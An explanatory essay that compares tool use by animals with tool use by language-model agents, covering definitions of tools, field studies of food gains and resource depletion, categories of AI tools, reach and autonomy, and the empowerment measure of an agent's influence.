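# Tool use by animals and AI systems, and how it extends their power to change the world

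## What counts as a tool, and what counts as an agent?

Tool use means achieving an effect with something outside one's own body. Scientists once thought that only humans used tools, but later found that apes, otters, crows and wasps do too. Since the early 2020s, engineers have also used the word "tools" for the external programs they connect to language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. A tool lets an animal or an AI system do things that it could not do alone, or could do only with more effort.

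A chimpanzee puts a nut on a flat stone and hits it with another stone until the shell cracks. An office assistant built on a language model is asked to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, so it writes a request that a calendar program carries out. Each case has a user, something outside the user, and a target that changes. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, find this three-part relation at the core of the classic definitions of animal tool use. Climbing a boulder by its ledges is not tool use under these definitions, because the climber acts on the rock directly.

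The chimpanzee and the assistant are also both agents, in the sense that each senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue some goal. This is close to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which requires only sensors and some means of acting, not a brain or a body. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies their definition to language models.

### Two definitions of animal tool use

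The standard definition of tool use comes from *Animal Tool Behavior*, a catalogue that Benjamin Beck published in 1980 and revised with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup in 2011. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* reports over 1,700 citations of the two editions. The 2011 edition defines tool use as "the external employment of an unattached or manipulable attached environmental object" to more efficiently change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or the user itself. The user must also hold and directly manipulate the tool during or before use, and must be responsible for orienting it properly.

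Each clause excludes an awkward case. The responsibility clause excludes a monkey that knocks branches loose as it flees and happens to slow its pursuers. In 1980 Beck required the object to be unattached, which excluded a laboratory rat that presses a lever for food. The revision relaxed that requirement because an animal can make good use of a stick that is still attached to its tree.

*Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (2007), by St. Amant and Horton, two computer scientists with an interest in robots, proposes the main rival to Beck's definition. They were struck by a wild gorilla that tested the depth of water with a stick as it waded. Most people would call this tool use, yet the stick doesn't change anything. Beck's definition covers the case only if learning the depth counts as a change in the gorilla's "condition", but that reading is so loose that a chimpanzee putting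 on a lost hat would also count as a tool user. St. Amant and Horton therefore define tool use as control over a freely manipulable external object in order either to change the physical properties of a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction" or to mediate the flow of information between the user and its surroundings or other animals.

St. Amant accepted in *On animals and tools* (2012) that the 2011 revision supersedes his own definition, but the revision did not include the clause about information. Dani and Ramsey report that Shumaker and his co-authors considered adding that "condition" may include what an animal senses or knows, and decided that the definition did not need it. The omission is fairly marginal for animals, but it matters much more for language models because many of their tools only fetch information.

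Both definitions also depend on the animal's goal, which an observer has to infer. St. Amant and Horton compare two animals that flatten the ground by striking it with an object: a wasp pounding the earth around its nest with a pebble, and a chimpanzee pounding a nut on the ground without managing to open it. Only the wasp is using a tool, because its goal is to flatten the earth. The chimpanzee is trying to get the kernel, so the nut is its target and not a tool. St. Amant raises the question of whether wasps have goals but doesn't settle it. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013), in *A Tool for Every Job*, prefer a definition that requires no judgement about what an animal understands. If "agent" is to cover both wasps and programs, an agent's "end" can simply be a result toward which its behaviour tends, whether or not the agent understands why the behaviour works.

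### Gulls, webs and nuts on the road

A gull that drops a shellfish on a rock and a vulture that breaks an egg with a stone both crack a shell in much the same physical way. Under the traditional standard, only the vulture uses a tool, because the gull doesn't move the rock. St. Amant and Horton's reasoning about the chimpanzee and the nut leads to the same conclusion, because the gull controls only the shellfish, which is the target.

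Critics find this distinction arbitrary, and they have a good argument. Both definitions count a sea otter as using a tool when it pounds a shell against a stone resting on its chest, but exclude a wrasse, a kind of fish, that pounds a shell against a fixed rock. Crain and colleagues call the two behaviours virtually identical. The distinction may still reflect a real difference. *Tools and Brains in Birds* (Lefebvre, Nicolakakis and Boire, 2002) collected 125 published cases of birds getting food or water with the help of objects. Of these, 39 were tool use in the strict sense and 86 were borderline, a class that includes dropping prey on hard ground. The strict tool users had larger brains for their body weight. This correlation across reports doesn't settle anything about an individual bird, but it suggests that handling a loose object may be more demanding for an animal than using a fixed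 one.

A spider's web raises a different difficulty because the spider makes it from its own body. John Alcock's 1972 definition excluded such objects. Dani and Ramsey read the 2011 definition as allowing them, while Crain and colleagues read it as excluding them. Even if the definition allows them, an ordinary web seems to fail because it hangs in place, and the spider does not hold it and aim it at the prey. The ogre-faced spider, however, makes a small web, holds it, and nets insects with it. So a spider can be a tool user, unless the web counts as part of the spider.

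When crows drop nuts on roads, both the facts and the definition of tool use are in dispute. Lefebvre and colleagues list American crows that drop nuts on asphalt, but they cite work suggesting that the birds may not systematically use cars to crack them. If a crow did leave its nuts for traffic to crack, the car would do the same job as the chimpanzee's stone, but the crow would neither hold nor steer it, so this would not count as tool use under the standard definition or its rival. It would seem to count under a looser definition from Crain and colleagues, in which a tool is a selected object outside the user that the user deliberately employs for an intermediate task.

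Human hunting raises the same problem. Shumaker and his co-authors count a spear and a bow as tools but class shooting with a rifle as "construction", alongside nest building, partly because the shooter never handles the bullet. Dani and Ramsey find this hard to accept. St. Amant and Horton avoid the problem by treating the rifle as a tool for accelerating the bullet. Asking what the user holds becomes less helpful as more machinery comes between the hand and the target.

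None of these definitions has settled what counts as a tool. Beck himself wrote that after 15 years of trying he had "not been totally successful", a remark quoted in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*. Crain and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on tool use from 1887 to 2009 and found 18 different definitions. Fewer than half of the publications clearly cited the one they used. *Impacted Bones* points out that the choice of definition may affect what researchers conclude about a primate's mental and manual abilities.

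### The language model and its harness

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that a developer has trained on a large amount of text. Given a stretch of text, it adds a likely next word or part of a word, then repeats the process. Further training makes it continue a question with an answer and an instruction with an attempt to follow it. By itself, it can only produce text. If a user asks for today's weather, it cannot look it up, and the answer was not in its training data, so it can only write something plausible.

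The harness is the ordinary program that surrounds the model. It gives the model a list of available tools, runs the calls that the model writes, and adds the results to the text that the model continues. In the meeting example, the harness contacts the calendar. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) formalizes this arrangement as a model that writes commands and an outside "oracle" that executes them and returns observations. Commands can change the oracle's memory, so the same command may later return a different answer. The model's text can therefore have lasting effects. A meeting that the assistant moved on Monday is still in its new calendar slot on Tuesday, even if the model retains nothing of the conversation.

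### How far the analogy with animals goes

Wang and colleagues based their definition of a language model's tool on the one for animals. They define it as an interface to a program that runs outside the model, with the model writing the call and supplying the inputs. Like the chimpanzee's stone, the program is external to its user and part of the environment. The two purposes that St. Amant and Horton distinguished also apply to language models. Looking up a colleague's free hours gathers information, like probing the water with a stick, while moving the meeting makes a change, which is closer to striking the nut.

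Physical handling does not carry over from animals to models, so a model would fail the standard definition for the same reason as the crow with its car. Even a model that directs a robot does not handle anything itself. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) describes experiments in which models direct robots in simulated homes. The model writes a request to go to an object or scan the room, a separate layer performs the movement, and the model receives images and a summary of whether the request went through. The request has an effect only because someone built a harness that carries it out. Unlike a chimpanzee, which picks up whatever stones lie about, a model has only the tools that people give it, and they can take those tools away.

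Some of a model's tools have no obvious animal counterpart. A calculator, for example, neither changes the outside world nor gives information about it. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) covers such cases by extending the idea of a tool beyond physical objects to "cognitive tools", which help in thinking through a problem in several steps.

A tool may itself be an agent. Among animals, such cases are marginal. A macaque facing an attacker will sometimes hold up an infant, and Beck counted the infant as a tool. St. Amant and Horton accept that case because the macaque uses the infant as if it were an inanimate object, but they exclude the wider range of behaviour in which one animal acts on a second to influence a third. *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) requires a robot's tool to be inanimate, because a second robot raises problems of communication and synchronization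 that belong to another field. Language models routinely use other agents as tools. A model may pass part of its work to a translation model, to another general model or, by telephone, to a person. It can treat all of them much as it treats a calculator, sending a request and getting back a result. The resemblance is superficial, since a person can refuse or lie, and a second model may have tools of its own.

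### Kinds of tools

In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) brought together about 140 experts to work out how to classify these tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, sorts them by what they let a model do. Perception tools fetch information about the environment, for instance by searching the internet or an internal database. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations, scratchpads and memory, process information. Action tools directly affect the environment. NIST's examples include calendars, logins, code execution, robotic arms, phone calls and sub-agents, which are other AI agents that work on part of the task.

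Wang and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, with "computation" in place of "reasoning", and they warn that a single tool may fall under several headings. For example, a model can use SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to calculate a square root, read a list of names or insert a new row. The labels therefore describe particular uses better than whole tools. They also help determine what counts as an agent. Wang and colleagues argue that a model whose only tool is a calculator may not be an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, because it neither perceives nor alters its surroundings.

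Tools also differ in how much they make possible. A function that moves calendar entries does one kind of thing. NIST's account mentions such application-specific tools and also "plausibly unlimited tools like code execution", which we call general-purpose tools. A web browser is another example. Each is a single tool, but it gives access to an environment whose uses nobody could list in advance. A model that can run code can also write functions that nobody gave it.

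For this reason, NIST also classifies tools by their permissions and environment. A tool with "write" access can change things as well as read them. An untrusted environment is one where anyone may have supplied the material, such as the open internet.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a chosen store of documents | Working in one application | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
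| Untrusted | "Deep research" on the open web | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

### Ability, action space, reach and autonomy

An AI system with tools can be "powerful" in at least four ways, which vary independently. They correspond roughly to reliability, functionality, access and autonomy, four of the seven bases for classification raised at the workshop.

Ability is how well the system performs a task with the tools it has. Two models may have the same calendar function, but one books the right hour while the other gets the time zone wrong.

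The action space is the set of actions a system can take at a given moment, and people outside the model choose it. For example, of the two simulators used for the simulated homes, BEHAVIOR provides dedicated tools for wiping and pouring. ProcTHOR lacks these tools, so a model there has to get similar effects by placing objects and operating devices. The model receives only the definitions of the tools its current simulator provides, so the same model has a different action space in each.

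Reach is everything outside itself that a deployed system can read or alter, given its tools and permissions. An assistant whose calendar tool works on one person's diary can take the same kinds of action as one whose tool works on the diaries of a whole company, but the second has far more reach.

NIST describes autonomy as how far an agent can "take initiative or exercise discretion" in using a tool without the user stepping in. A calendar assistant that proposes a new meeting time and waits for the user to approve it has little autonomy, while one that rearranges the user's week overnight has much more, though both may have the same model, tools and permissions.

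A very able model with no tools can change things outside the conversation only through the person who reads its answers, while a mediocre model with write access to a company's calendars can disrupt everyone's schedule. A confirmation step reduces a model's autonomy but doesn't change its permissions, so its reach stays the same. General-purpose tools tie ability and action space more closely together. Permission to run any code adds a vast number of actions to the model's action space at once, but how many of them it can use depends on how well it programs.

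## How much do tools change what animals can do?

Most of the research on what animals gain from tools concerns food. A tool may let an animal eat something it could not otherwise open or reach, or may only make a familiar food quicker or safer to eat. Bearded capuchin monkeys in mangrove swamps, for example, eat crabs with or without tools, but only the tool users seem able to eat the snails, according to *Coupling of coastal activity with tidal cycles is stronger in tool-using capuchins*.

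### Nuts, larvae and shellfish

Wild chimpanzees in parts of West Africa crack hard nuts between a hammer and an anvil. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, they crack about 270 nuts a day on average, which takes about two hours. They carry around 12 nuts to the anvil at a time, so a day's cracking involves more than 20 trips. Günther and Boesch estimated in 1993 that the nuts provide about nine times the energy the chimpanzees spend cracking them.

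That is a high return, but the chimpanzees' gain from having hammers is the difference between the nuts and whatever other food they would have found in those two hours. The return also varies with the tool and the user. *Learning curves and teaching when acquiring nut-cracking in humans and chimpanzees* reports that heavier stone hammers open nuts with fewer hits.

New Caledonian crows use sticks to fish beetle larvae out of dead wood. They are shy forest birds, so it is hard to learn what they eat by watching them. Rutz, Bluff and colleagues (2010), in *The Ecological Significance of Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, instead estimated the birds' diet from their blood and feathers. Foods differ slightly in their proportions of heavy and light forms of the same chemical elements, and these differences carry over into the tissues of whatever eats them. The larvae have an unusual diet, so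 they leave a distinctive trace, as CORDIS's *Study highlights impact of tool use on crows diet* explains. The researchers compared the crows' tissues with their likely foods and used a statistical model to estimate how much each food contributed. The larvae supplied over 40% of the fat in the crows' diet and about 15% of the protein, according to Science Update's *Crow Tools* (2010). A few larvae can meet a crow's energy needs for a day.

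Direct observation suggested a more modest role for tools. For *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows*, Troscianko and Rutz (2015) attached miniature cameras to the tails of 19 crows and got about 12 hours of footage from ten of them. The birds spent 3% of that time making, carrying or using tools, and 19% of their foraging involved tools. Only four of the ten used a tool, although the recordings were too short to show that the other six never do. About 21 minutes of tool use in paperbark trees produced at most five prey items. One crow spent three minutes making a hooked stick before it could start probing.

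The two results are compatible. The area had no freshly fallen logs full of larvae when the cameras were running, so the crows had little chance to use their tools on the most rewarding prey. How much a stick helps a crow seems to depend heavily on what food is available in the forest at the time.

California sea otters break open hard-shelled prey with rocks, shells and discarded bottles. Law, Tinker and colleagues (2024), in *Tool use increases mechanical foraging success and tooth health in southern sea otters*, analysed long-term records of 196 radio-tagged otters. Some used tools more than 90% of the time when feeding and others rarely or never, as Dunham reported for Reuters in *Sea otters get more prey and reduce tooth damage using tools*. This variation let the researchers compare otters along the same coast. Their published data include each otter's rate of tool use, the average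 hardness of its prey, its calorie intake per minute and how much dentine, the layer beneath the enamel, was exposed in its teeth.

Otters that used tools often, especially females, ate larger and harder prey and had less tooth damage. An otter that can no longer bite may starve. UC Santa Cruz's *Sea otters use tools when feeding to survive a changing world* reports that tool-using females ate prey up to 35% harder than the prey of tool-using males. Because both groups used tools, this figure does not measure how much a tool adds.

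Tools seem to help otters maintain their calorie intake when their preferred prey runs low. Otters prefer large abalone and sea urchins, which they can open easily, but they eat so many that these become scarce. They then turn to crabs, clams, mussels and snails, which are harder to open, and tools let them eat these with less damage to their teeth. This evidence is observational, so otters that use tools often may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the prey they specialize in. But the mechanism is plausible, because some large prey were too tough to bite open, based on the force needed to break them and the estimated strength of an otter's bite.

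Tools may help most where an animal lacks strength. Female otters, for example, are smaller than males, have a weaker bite, and need extra calories to raise pups. Similarly, among the chimpanzees of Fongoli in Senegal, males make 70% of all captures, but females do most of the tool-assisted hunting.

Animals can also apply a technique for one food to another. People reportedly brought oil palms to the Thai island of Yao Noi around 2004, and within about 13 years the island's long-tailed macaques were cracking the nuts with stones. *Technological Response of Wild Macaques (Macaca fascicularis) to Anthropogenic Change* suggests that they adapted a technique that macaques already used on shellfish. If this hypothesis is right, a tool can be useful for foods that were not available locally when the animals learned to use it.

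These studies measure how tools affect animals' food and teeth. The most direct test of a tool's value to an animal would be whether tool users leave more surviving offspring, but that is much harder to establish.

### A cow with a brush

In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg, two researchers in Vienna, published the first report of tool use by a cow. Science News' *This tool-using cow defies expectations for bovine braininess* (2026) describes how Veronika, a pet Brown Swiss, uses a deck brush to scratch places she can't otherwise reach. The researchers laid the brush on the ground in random positions and recorded which end she chose and where she scratched. Over repeated sessions her choices were consistent and suited the part of her body she was scratching, according to Popular Science's *Veronika the Cow shocks scientists by using a tool*. She used both ends of the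 brush, a form of multipurpose tool use that researchers had previously recorded only in humans and in chimpanzees in central Africa, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

Veronika shows that a cow can use a tool flexibly, and the repeated trials make luck an unlikely explanation. But one cow isn't enough to show how many others could do the same. She has lived longer than most cows, in an open meadow, with daily human contact and plenty of objects to handle. Vetmeduni, the Viennese university where the researchers work, suggests that these conditions probably allowed the behaviour to emerge. Veronika may also be an unusual cow, and researchers would have to give other cows a similar life to find out. Auersperg says that the finding is not a claim that cows are smarter than people thought.

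The case also provides little evidence of how much tools matter to cattle. Veronika uses her brush to scratch her back, while a crow may use a stick to get a large part of its diet.

### Do animal tools change the surroundings?

Tools that help animals open more food may eventually lead them to deplete it. Luncz, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Resource depletion through primate stone technology*, tested this on two Thai islands less than 400 metres apart, where long-tailed macaques crack shellfish with stones. Koram has at least 80 macaques, 26 of which regularly used tools during the study, while NomSao has nine, four of which used tools. Each tool user on NomSao had almost three times as much shoreline to forage on as on Koram, so the macaques there put much less pressure on the shellfish.

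The shellfish were smaller on Koram than on NomSao, and two of the three snail species counted were scarcer. In 14 one-square-metre plots on each island, the researchers found 181 periwinkles on Koram and 568 on NomSao. About 62% of the periwinkles measured on Koram were below the size at which the species reportedly breeds, compared with none on NomSao. Perry and Codding (2017) point out in *Monkeys overharvest shellfish*, a commentary on the study, that the average rock oyster on Koram was about 60% the size of the average one on NomSao.

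The macaques on Koram also used smaller stones, even though the stones lying on its shores were larger on average. Luncz and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the macaques take the largest shellfish first, then choose smaller stones to open the smaller shellfish that remain. If the shellfish dwindle far enough, cracking them may stop being worth the effort, and the macaques could lose the skill.

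The team checked several other explanations. Shellfish of the same size were equally mature on both islands, which suggests that the macaques had recently eaten the large ones and that the shellfish had not evolved to breed at a smaller size. In a year of daily observation on Koram, the researchers saw someone gathering seafood only once, and that person was taking a species the macaques don't eat.

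Still, two islands are a small sample. The study also compares an island with many tool users to one with few, and includes no similar island where macaques forage without tools, so it can't fully separate the effect of the stones from the effect of crowding. The stones must matter to some extent, because the macaques could not get at this food without them. But people also give the macaques food and water on both islands, which probably helps explain why Koram has so many.

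The researchers calculate that the tool users on Koram would eat almost 61,000 periwinkles a year, slightly more than the island's estimated stock of 60,163. Their figure for consumption is doubtful, because they multiply 1.6 periwinkles per macaque by four hours of foraging a day, as if 1.6 were an hourly rate. But they also report 1.6 as the number a macaque eats per day, and their total for all shellfish uses daily rates. If 1.6 is a daily rate, the macaques would eat about 15,000 periwinkles a year, a quarter of the stock. Larvae drifting in on the currents would also help replenish the stock. The differences in size and number between the islands are much better evidence and don't depend on this calculation.

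Other animals leave smaller marks. *Wild sea otter mussel pounding leaves archaeological traces* reports that, over ten years at one site in California, sea otters repeatedly pounded mussels on the same rocks, which wore the rocks down in a distinctive way and left piles of broken shells below them. These traces may help archaeologists find places where otters once lived.

### The case that tools matter little

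The biologists Michael Hansell and Graeme Ruxton argued in 2008 that tool use is rare and often has little ecological importance compared with nests, dams, webs and other things that animals build. A beaver's dam turns part of a stream into a pond, which changes living conditions for many other species. Most birds raise their young in nests, but only a few species use tools. As far as we know, even the macaques on Koram have changed only the shellfish along a short stretch of coast.

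The 2011 edition of *Animal Tool Behavior*, by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck, supports the view that tool use is rare. It lists tool users in only four of the more than 30 phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom. They include sea urchins, crabs, snails, octopuses and fish as well as birds and mammals, but a group can be listed even if very few of its species use tools. *The puzzling pattern of tool use in the animal kingdom*, in The Oxford Scientist, likewise describes tool use as widespread across animal groups but very rare.

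Sea otters provide another reason to agree with Hansell and Ruxton. Their best-known ecological effect is protecting kelp forests by eating the urchins that graze on them. Yet urchins are among the prey that otters can open most easily without a tool. Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for an Archaeology of Sea Otter Tool Use* reports that none of the otters that specialize in urchins use tools on them. Otters therefore seem to have their largest ecological effect mostly without tools.

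Tools may also seem more important than they are because of the interest researchers take in them. Guillette and Healy argue in *Nest building, the forgotten behaviour* that scientists who study animal minds have given much more attention to toolmaking by birds than to nest building.

Hansell and Ruxton's argument is convincing for animals in general but weaker for the animals that rely on tools. A New Caledonian crow's stick has little effect on the forest, but the crow may get over 40% of its fat by using it. Law and colleagues argue that otters may need tools to survive once they have run out of easy prey.

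### Why is tool use so rare?

Few animals use tools, even though tools can be this useful. *Why do animals use tools?* argues that a tool is a burden unless it makes an impossible task possible, makes a task quicker or brings a greater reward. Many animals can already do the job with their bodies. An otter can push an urchin's spines aside with its paws and bite through the thin shell, so fetching a rock would only slow it down. Urchins made up 75% of the diet of otters in the Aleutian Islands, where researchers rarely saw otters use tools. Otters that specialize in snails have much more use for a rock, and they tend to keep using one even on prey that other otters open without it.

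Learning to use tools also takes a long time. Young chimpanzees may try to crack nuts for months or years without opening any. At Bossou, in Guinea, they begin to succeed with oil-palm nuts between the ages of three and a half and six, according to *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*. Some members of nut-cracking communities never learn. New Caledonian crows rarely extract larvae before their first or second year, and the work is slow even for adults, according to CORDIS. A short-lived animal, or one whose parents stop feeding it early, may not have time to learn.

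An animal also needs the tool and the food in the same place. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest almost never find a hammer, an anvil and nuts together, so they have to bring them together. They carry hammers further for hard nuts, because suitable stones are rare. But opportunity can't fully explain which chimpanzees crack nuts. The behavior is almost entirely absent in East and Central Africa, although nuts, stones and roots that could serve as anvils are all available there.

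Perhaps nobody in those communities has invented the technique, or the inventor's neighbours did not learn it. This would fit with Veronika, whose species also seems to have been able to use tools without usually doing so.

Some birds inherit more of their ability to use tools. New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and the woodpecker finches of the Galápagos all develop basic stick use even if they never see an adult use a tool while growing up, according to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. In crows, this may have evolved from an older habit of hiding food, which gave them a tendency to push objects into holes. Another proposal is that stick use evolved from building nests with sticks. On either account, tool use grew out of something the birds' ancestors already did, and a species without a suitable earlier behavior may be less likely to develop it.

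### What is different about humans?

Humans routinely use tools to make other tools, which animals in the wild rarely do. A New Caledonian crow makes a hook by snapping off a forked twig and shaping the end with its bill. *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* describes this as the only known example of hook-making by a nonhuman species. A person, by contrast, can strike one stone with another to make a sharp flake, then use the flake to shape a wooden spear. The earliest deliberately flaked stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, according to *Group-specific archaeological signatures of stone tool use in wild macaques*. When tools are used this way, each new one can increase the number of other tools its owner can make.

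Human skills also build up over generations. *Impacted Bones* reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts in the Taï forest for at least 4,300 years, or about 200 generations. Neighbouring communities there have preferred different hammers for decades, even though females often move between them. So chimpanzees seem to pass on traditions, but they still crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil. People were making tools with barbed edges about 90,000 years ago, and these barbs led to productive fishing gear and deadlier weapons. Researchers call this cumulative culture. Each generation learns the improved version and may improve it again, until people depend on things that none of them could have invented alone.

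The contrast may be less sharp than the archaeology suggests. Stones survive for thousands of years, but a better stick or a better way of holding a hammer leaves little trace, so chimpanzees may have made improvements that nobody can now detect. Even so, human tools have had far greater effects. The macaques on Koram have made some shellfish smaller and scarcer, whereas Perry and Codding note that some human hunting and fishing tools have helped drive species to extinction. They also note that evidence of humans changing their prey through harvesting goes back at least 50,000 years.

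People also use energy from outside their own bodies. A chimpanzee's hammer concentrates the force of its arm, but nearly all the energy of the blow comes from food the chimpanzee has eaten. An engine gets its energy from fuel, so its power isn't limited by what its user eats. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on a little under 100 watts, because that food contains about 8.4 million joules and a day has 86,400 seconds. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2024) puts the world's primary energy use in 2023 at about 620 exajoules, or 620 billion billion joules. Divided among roughly 8.1 billion people, this is about 2,400 watts each, or about 24 times the power an adult gets from food.

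Energy use per person varies widely between countries. The average also counts the energy in fuel before power stations and engines turn much of it into waste heat. But even if two-thirds were wasted, the remainder would still average about eight times the power of the human body per person.

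## Why would tools give an agent more influence over the future?

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, though they can't have reached that answer by comparing the rest of their lives with and without a corkscrew. The researchers suggest that people value being prepared, which would also explain why almost everyone would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. In each pair, the first condition leaves more options open.

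A corkscrew is a tool, so the same idea leads to a general argument that tools increase influence. It has four premises:

1. An agent's influence over the future depends on which outcomes it can bring about at will.
2. A tool that the agent can use adds outcomes to that set, or makes some of them more reliable.
3. An agent that can bring about more outcomes at will can serve more goals.
4. Some tools help the agent get further tools.

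If all four hold, tools tend to increase an agent's influence, and some tools keep increasing it. An agent brings about an outcome "at will" if its choice leads to that outcome and another choice would have led to a different one. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket doesn't win at will, because they couldn't have known which ticket to choose. Leverage is how much later states of the world depend on an agent's choices in this way.

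### Where the premises can fail

An agent can have a large impact with little leverage. The macaques on Koram seem to have made the island's shellfish smaller, but nothing suggests they could steer the change. Ignorance also limits leverage. A thief can physically enter any four-digit code into a safe, but he can't open it at will because he doesn't know which of the 10,000 codes is right. Other people may have a veto, as when an assistant can only propose a new meeting time and its user often says no. Outcomes can also compete for the same resources. Someone with £100 may be able to afford shoes or a train ticket but not both, so a list of everything they could buy overstates what they can have.

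A new tool doesn't always expand what an agent can achieve, even if the agent could ignore it and act as before. Having the tool can be a burden, and an otter that carried a rock to every urchin would only eat more slowly. The agent also needs enough skill to use the tool, which young chimpanzees may take years to acquire. Even when the owner is skilled and the tool is no burden, the reactions of others can make it harmful. For example, robbers have a reason to threaten a shop clerk who can open the safe. A time lock takes away the clerk's ability to open it but makes the clerk safer, as long as the robbers know about the lock.

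A tool that makes more outcomes possible serves more goals only if those outcomes differ in ways that matter to the goals. Someone who just wants to read gains little from a lamp with 200 shades of white, and choosing a shade takes time. Access to more markets gives an investor more possible outcomes, but without good judgement many of them are losses. When agents compete, a tool's value depends on who else has it. A lighter bicycle may help a cyclist win a race, but if every rider gets one, they may all finish sooner in the same order.

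Only some tools help an agent make other tools. A stick can pull a larva out of a log, but it doesn't help to make another stick. An agent that makes one tool in order to make another spends effort now on something it can use only later, and it may need to use several skills in a row. An agent that completes each of five steps 90% of the time completes all five only about 59% of the time. Others may also control what the agent needs to make tools. Some AI systems can write their own tools, for example, but they normally need someone to give them a place to run code.

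The argument therefore suggests that tools tend to increase an agent's influence over the future. A tool does this when the agent can use it, when the gain outweighs what the agent gives up for it, and when others don't respond in a way that cancels the gain.

### Tools that add and tools that multiply

A corkscrew adds one kind of action, which is useful only when there is a cork to pull. Money affects a much wider range of later actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do should generally choose actions that lead to more money, status, power or control, because these keep more options open.

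Software can have a similar effect. Suppose an office assistant has ten functions, each of which changes something for one employee. Adding a function that books taxis gives it one more ability, but adding one that repeats any other function for every employee multiplies the reach of all ten.

Money and code extend an agent's influence in different ways. Money gives its owner many options but not all of them at once, because money spent on a taxi is gone. A working program can run again tomorrow at little extra cost, but it speeds up only the steps it performs. If a contract takes one day to write and another to get approved, a program that writes it instantly only halves the total time.

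The benefits of tools can compound when those tools help to make better tools. Suppose each new generation of a tool increases output by 10% of the original amount. After 20 generations, output has tripled. If each generation instead increases output by 10% of the current amount, because it helps to build the next one, output after 20 generations is 6.7 times the original. This compounding continues only while each improvement makes the next one easier, and a lack of materials, skill or other people's permission may end it sooner.

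### Empowerment: leverage in bits

Klyubin and colleagues turned the idea of keeping options open into a number that they call empowerment. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later observes:

E = max I(A; S), where the maximum is over all distributions p(a)

- A is the sequence of actions that the agent takes over a fixed number of steps.
- S is what the agent observes after the last step.
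- p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a particular sequence.
- I(A; S) is the mutual information between actions and observation, meaning the average number of bits that S reveals about A. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information equals the uncertainty about S before anyone knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.
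- "Max" means that the calculation uses whichever p(a) makes the mutual information largest.

Empowerment is like an agent's ability to use the world to send a message to its later self. The agent encodes the message in its actions, and its later self tries to work out from the state of the world which actions it chose. If all its actions lead to the same observation, no message gets through and empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably produce two states that it can tell apart, it can send one bit. The most information that a channel can carry is its channel capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own senses.

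The maximum refers to what the agent could do, so an agent may have high empowerment and do nothing, just as someone may own a corkscrew and never open a bottle.

When chance plays no part, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation. The agent can then send the most information by making every observation it can reach equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach, so doubling that number adds one bit.

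Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that can stay put or move one square at a time on an endless grid. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that it can't move blocks some of its paths and lowers this figure to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach the same square with the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

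Empowerment counts only effects the agent can perceive, which explains the result for the unseen box. This makes it a better measure of how much control an agent has than of how dangerous it is. Someone who unknowingly starts a fire changes the world a great deal, but the fire adds nothing to their empowerment if they never observe its effects.

It also means that tools which only fetch information can increase empowerment. They can show the agent the results of its actions, as sight of the box does, or let it find out in advance what its actions will do. For example, if a light switch's wiring is reversed on half of all days, an agent that doesn't know today's wiring has no control over the light, because "up" and "down" are equally likely to turn it on. With a tool that looks up the wiring, the agent can turn the light on or off as it likes, so its empowerment rises from zero to one bit.

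### Ten switches

A slightly larger example shows how empowerment grows as an agent gets more use out of a tool. Suppose a system can see ten on/off switches, and each call to a tool lets it flip one switch or none.

Without the tool, the switches stay as they are, so there is one outcome and the system has 0 bits. With one call, it can leave the switches alone or flip any one of ten, which makes 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits. With three calls, it can change up to three switches. There is 1 way to change none, 10 ways to change one, 45 to change two and 120 to change three, for a total of 176 outcomes, or 7.46 bits. With ten calls, it can reach all 1,024 arrangements, or 10 bits.

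An eleventh call adds nothing, because the system can already reach every arrangement. Salge and colleagues describe a similar limit in a small maze, where an agent with enough steps can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. They use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for the general problem that empowerment gives an agent no reason to prefer one place to another if it can do anything from anywhere.

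The example also shows the difference between adding and multiplying. Suppose the system gets a second tool that runs a short script, which can flip any combination of switches at once. One call can then reach any of 1,024 outcomes instead of 11. With 1,000 switches, three calls to the first tool would give about 27 bits, while a single script would give 1,000.

So far we have assumed that every call works. Now suppose there is just one switch, and a call to flip it fails 20% of the time. The system's empowerment is then about 0.62 bits instead of 1. It drops by more than 20% because a switch in its original position could mean either that the system left it alone or that it tried to flip it and failed. To convey the most information, the system would try to flip the switch about 44% of the time, because leaving it alone is the more reliable signal.

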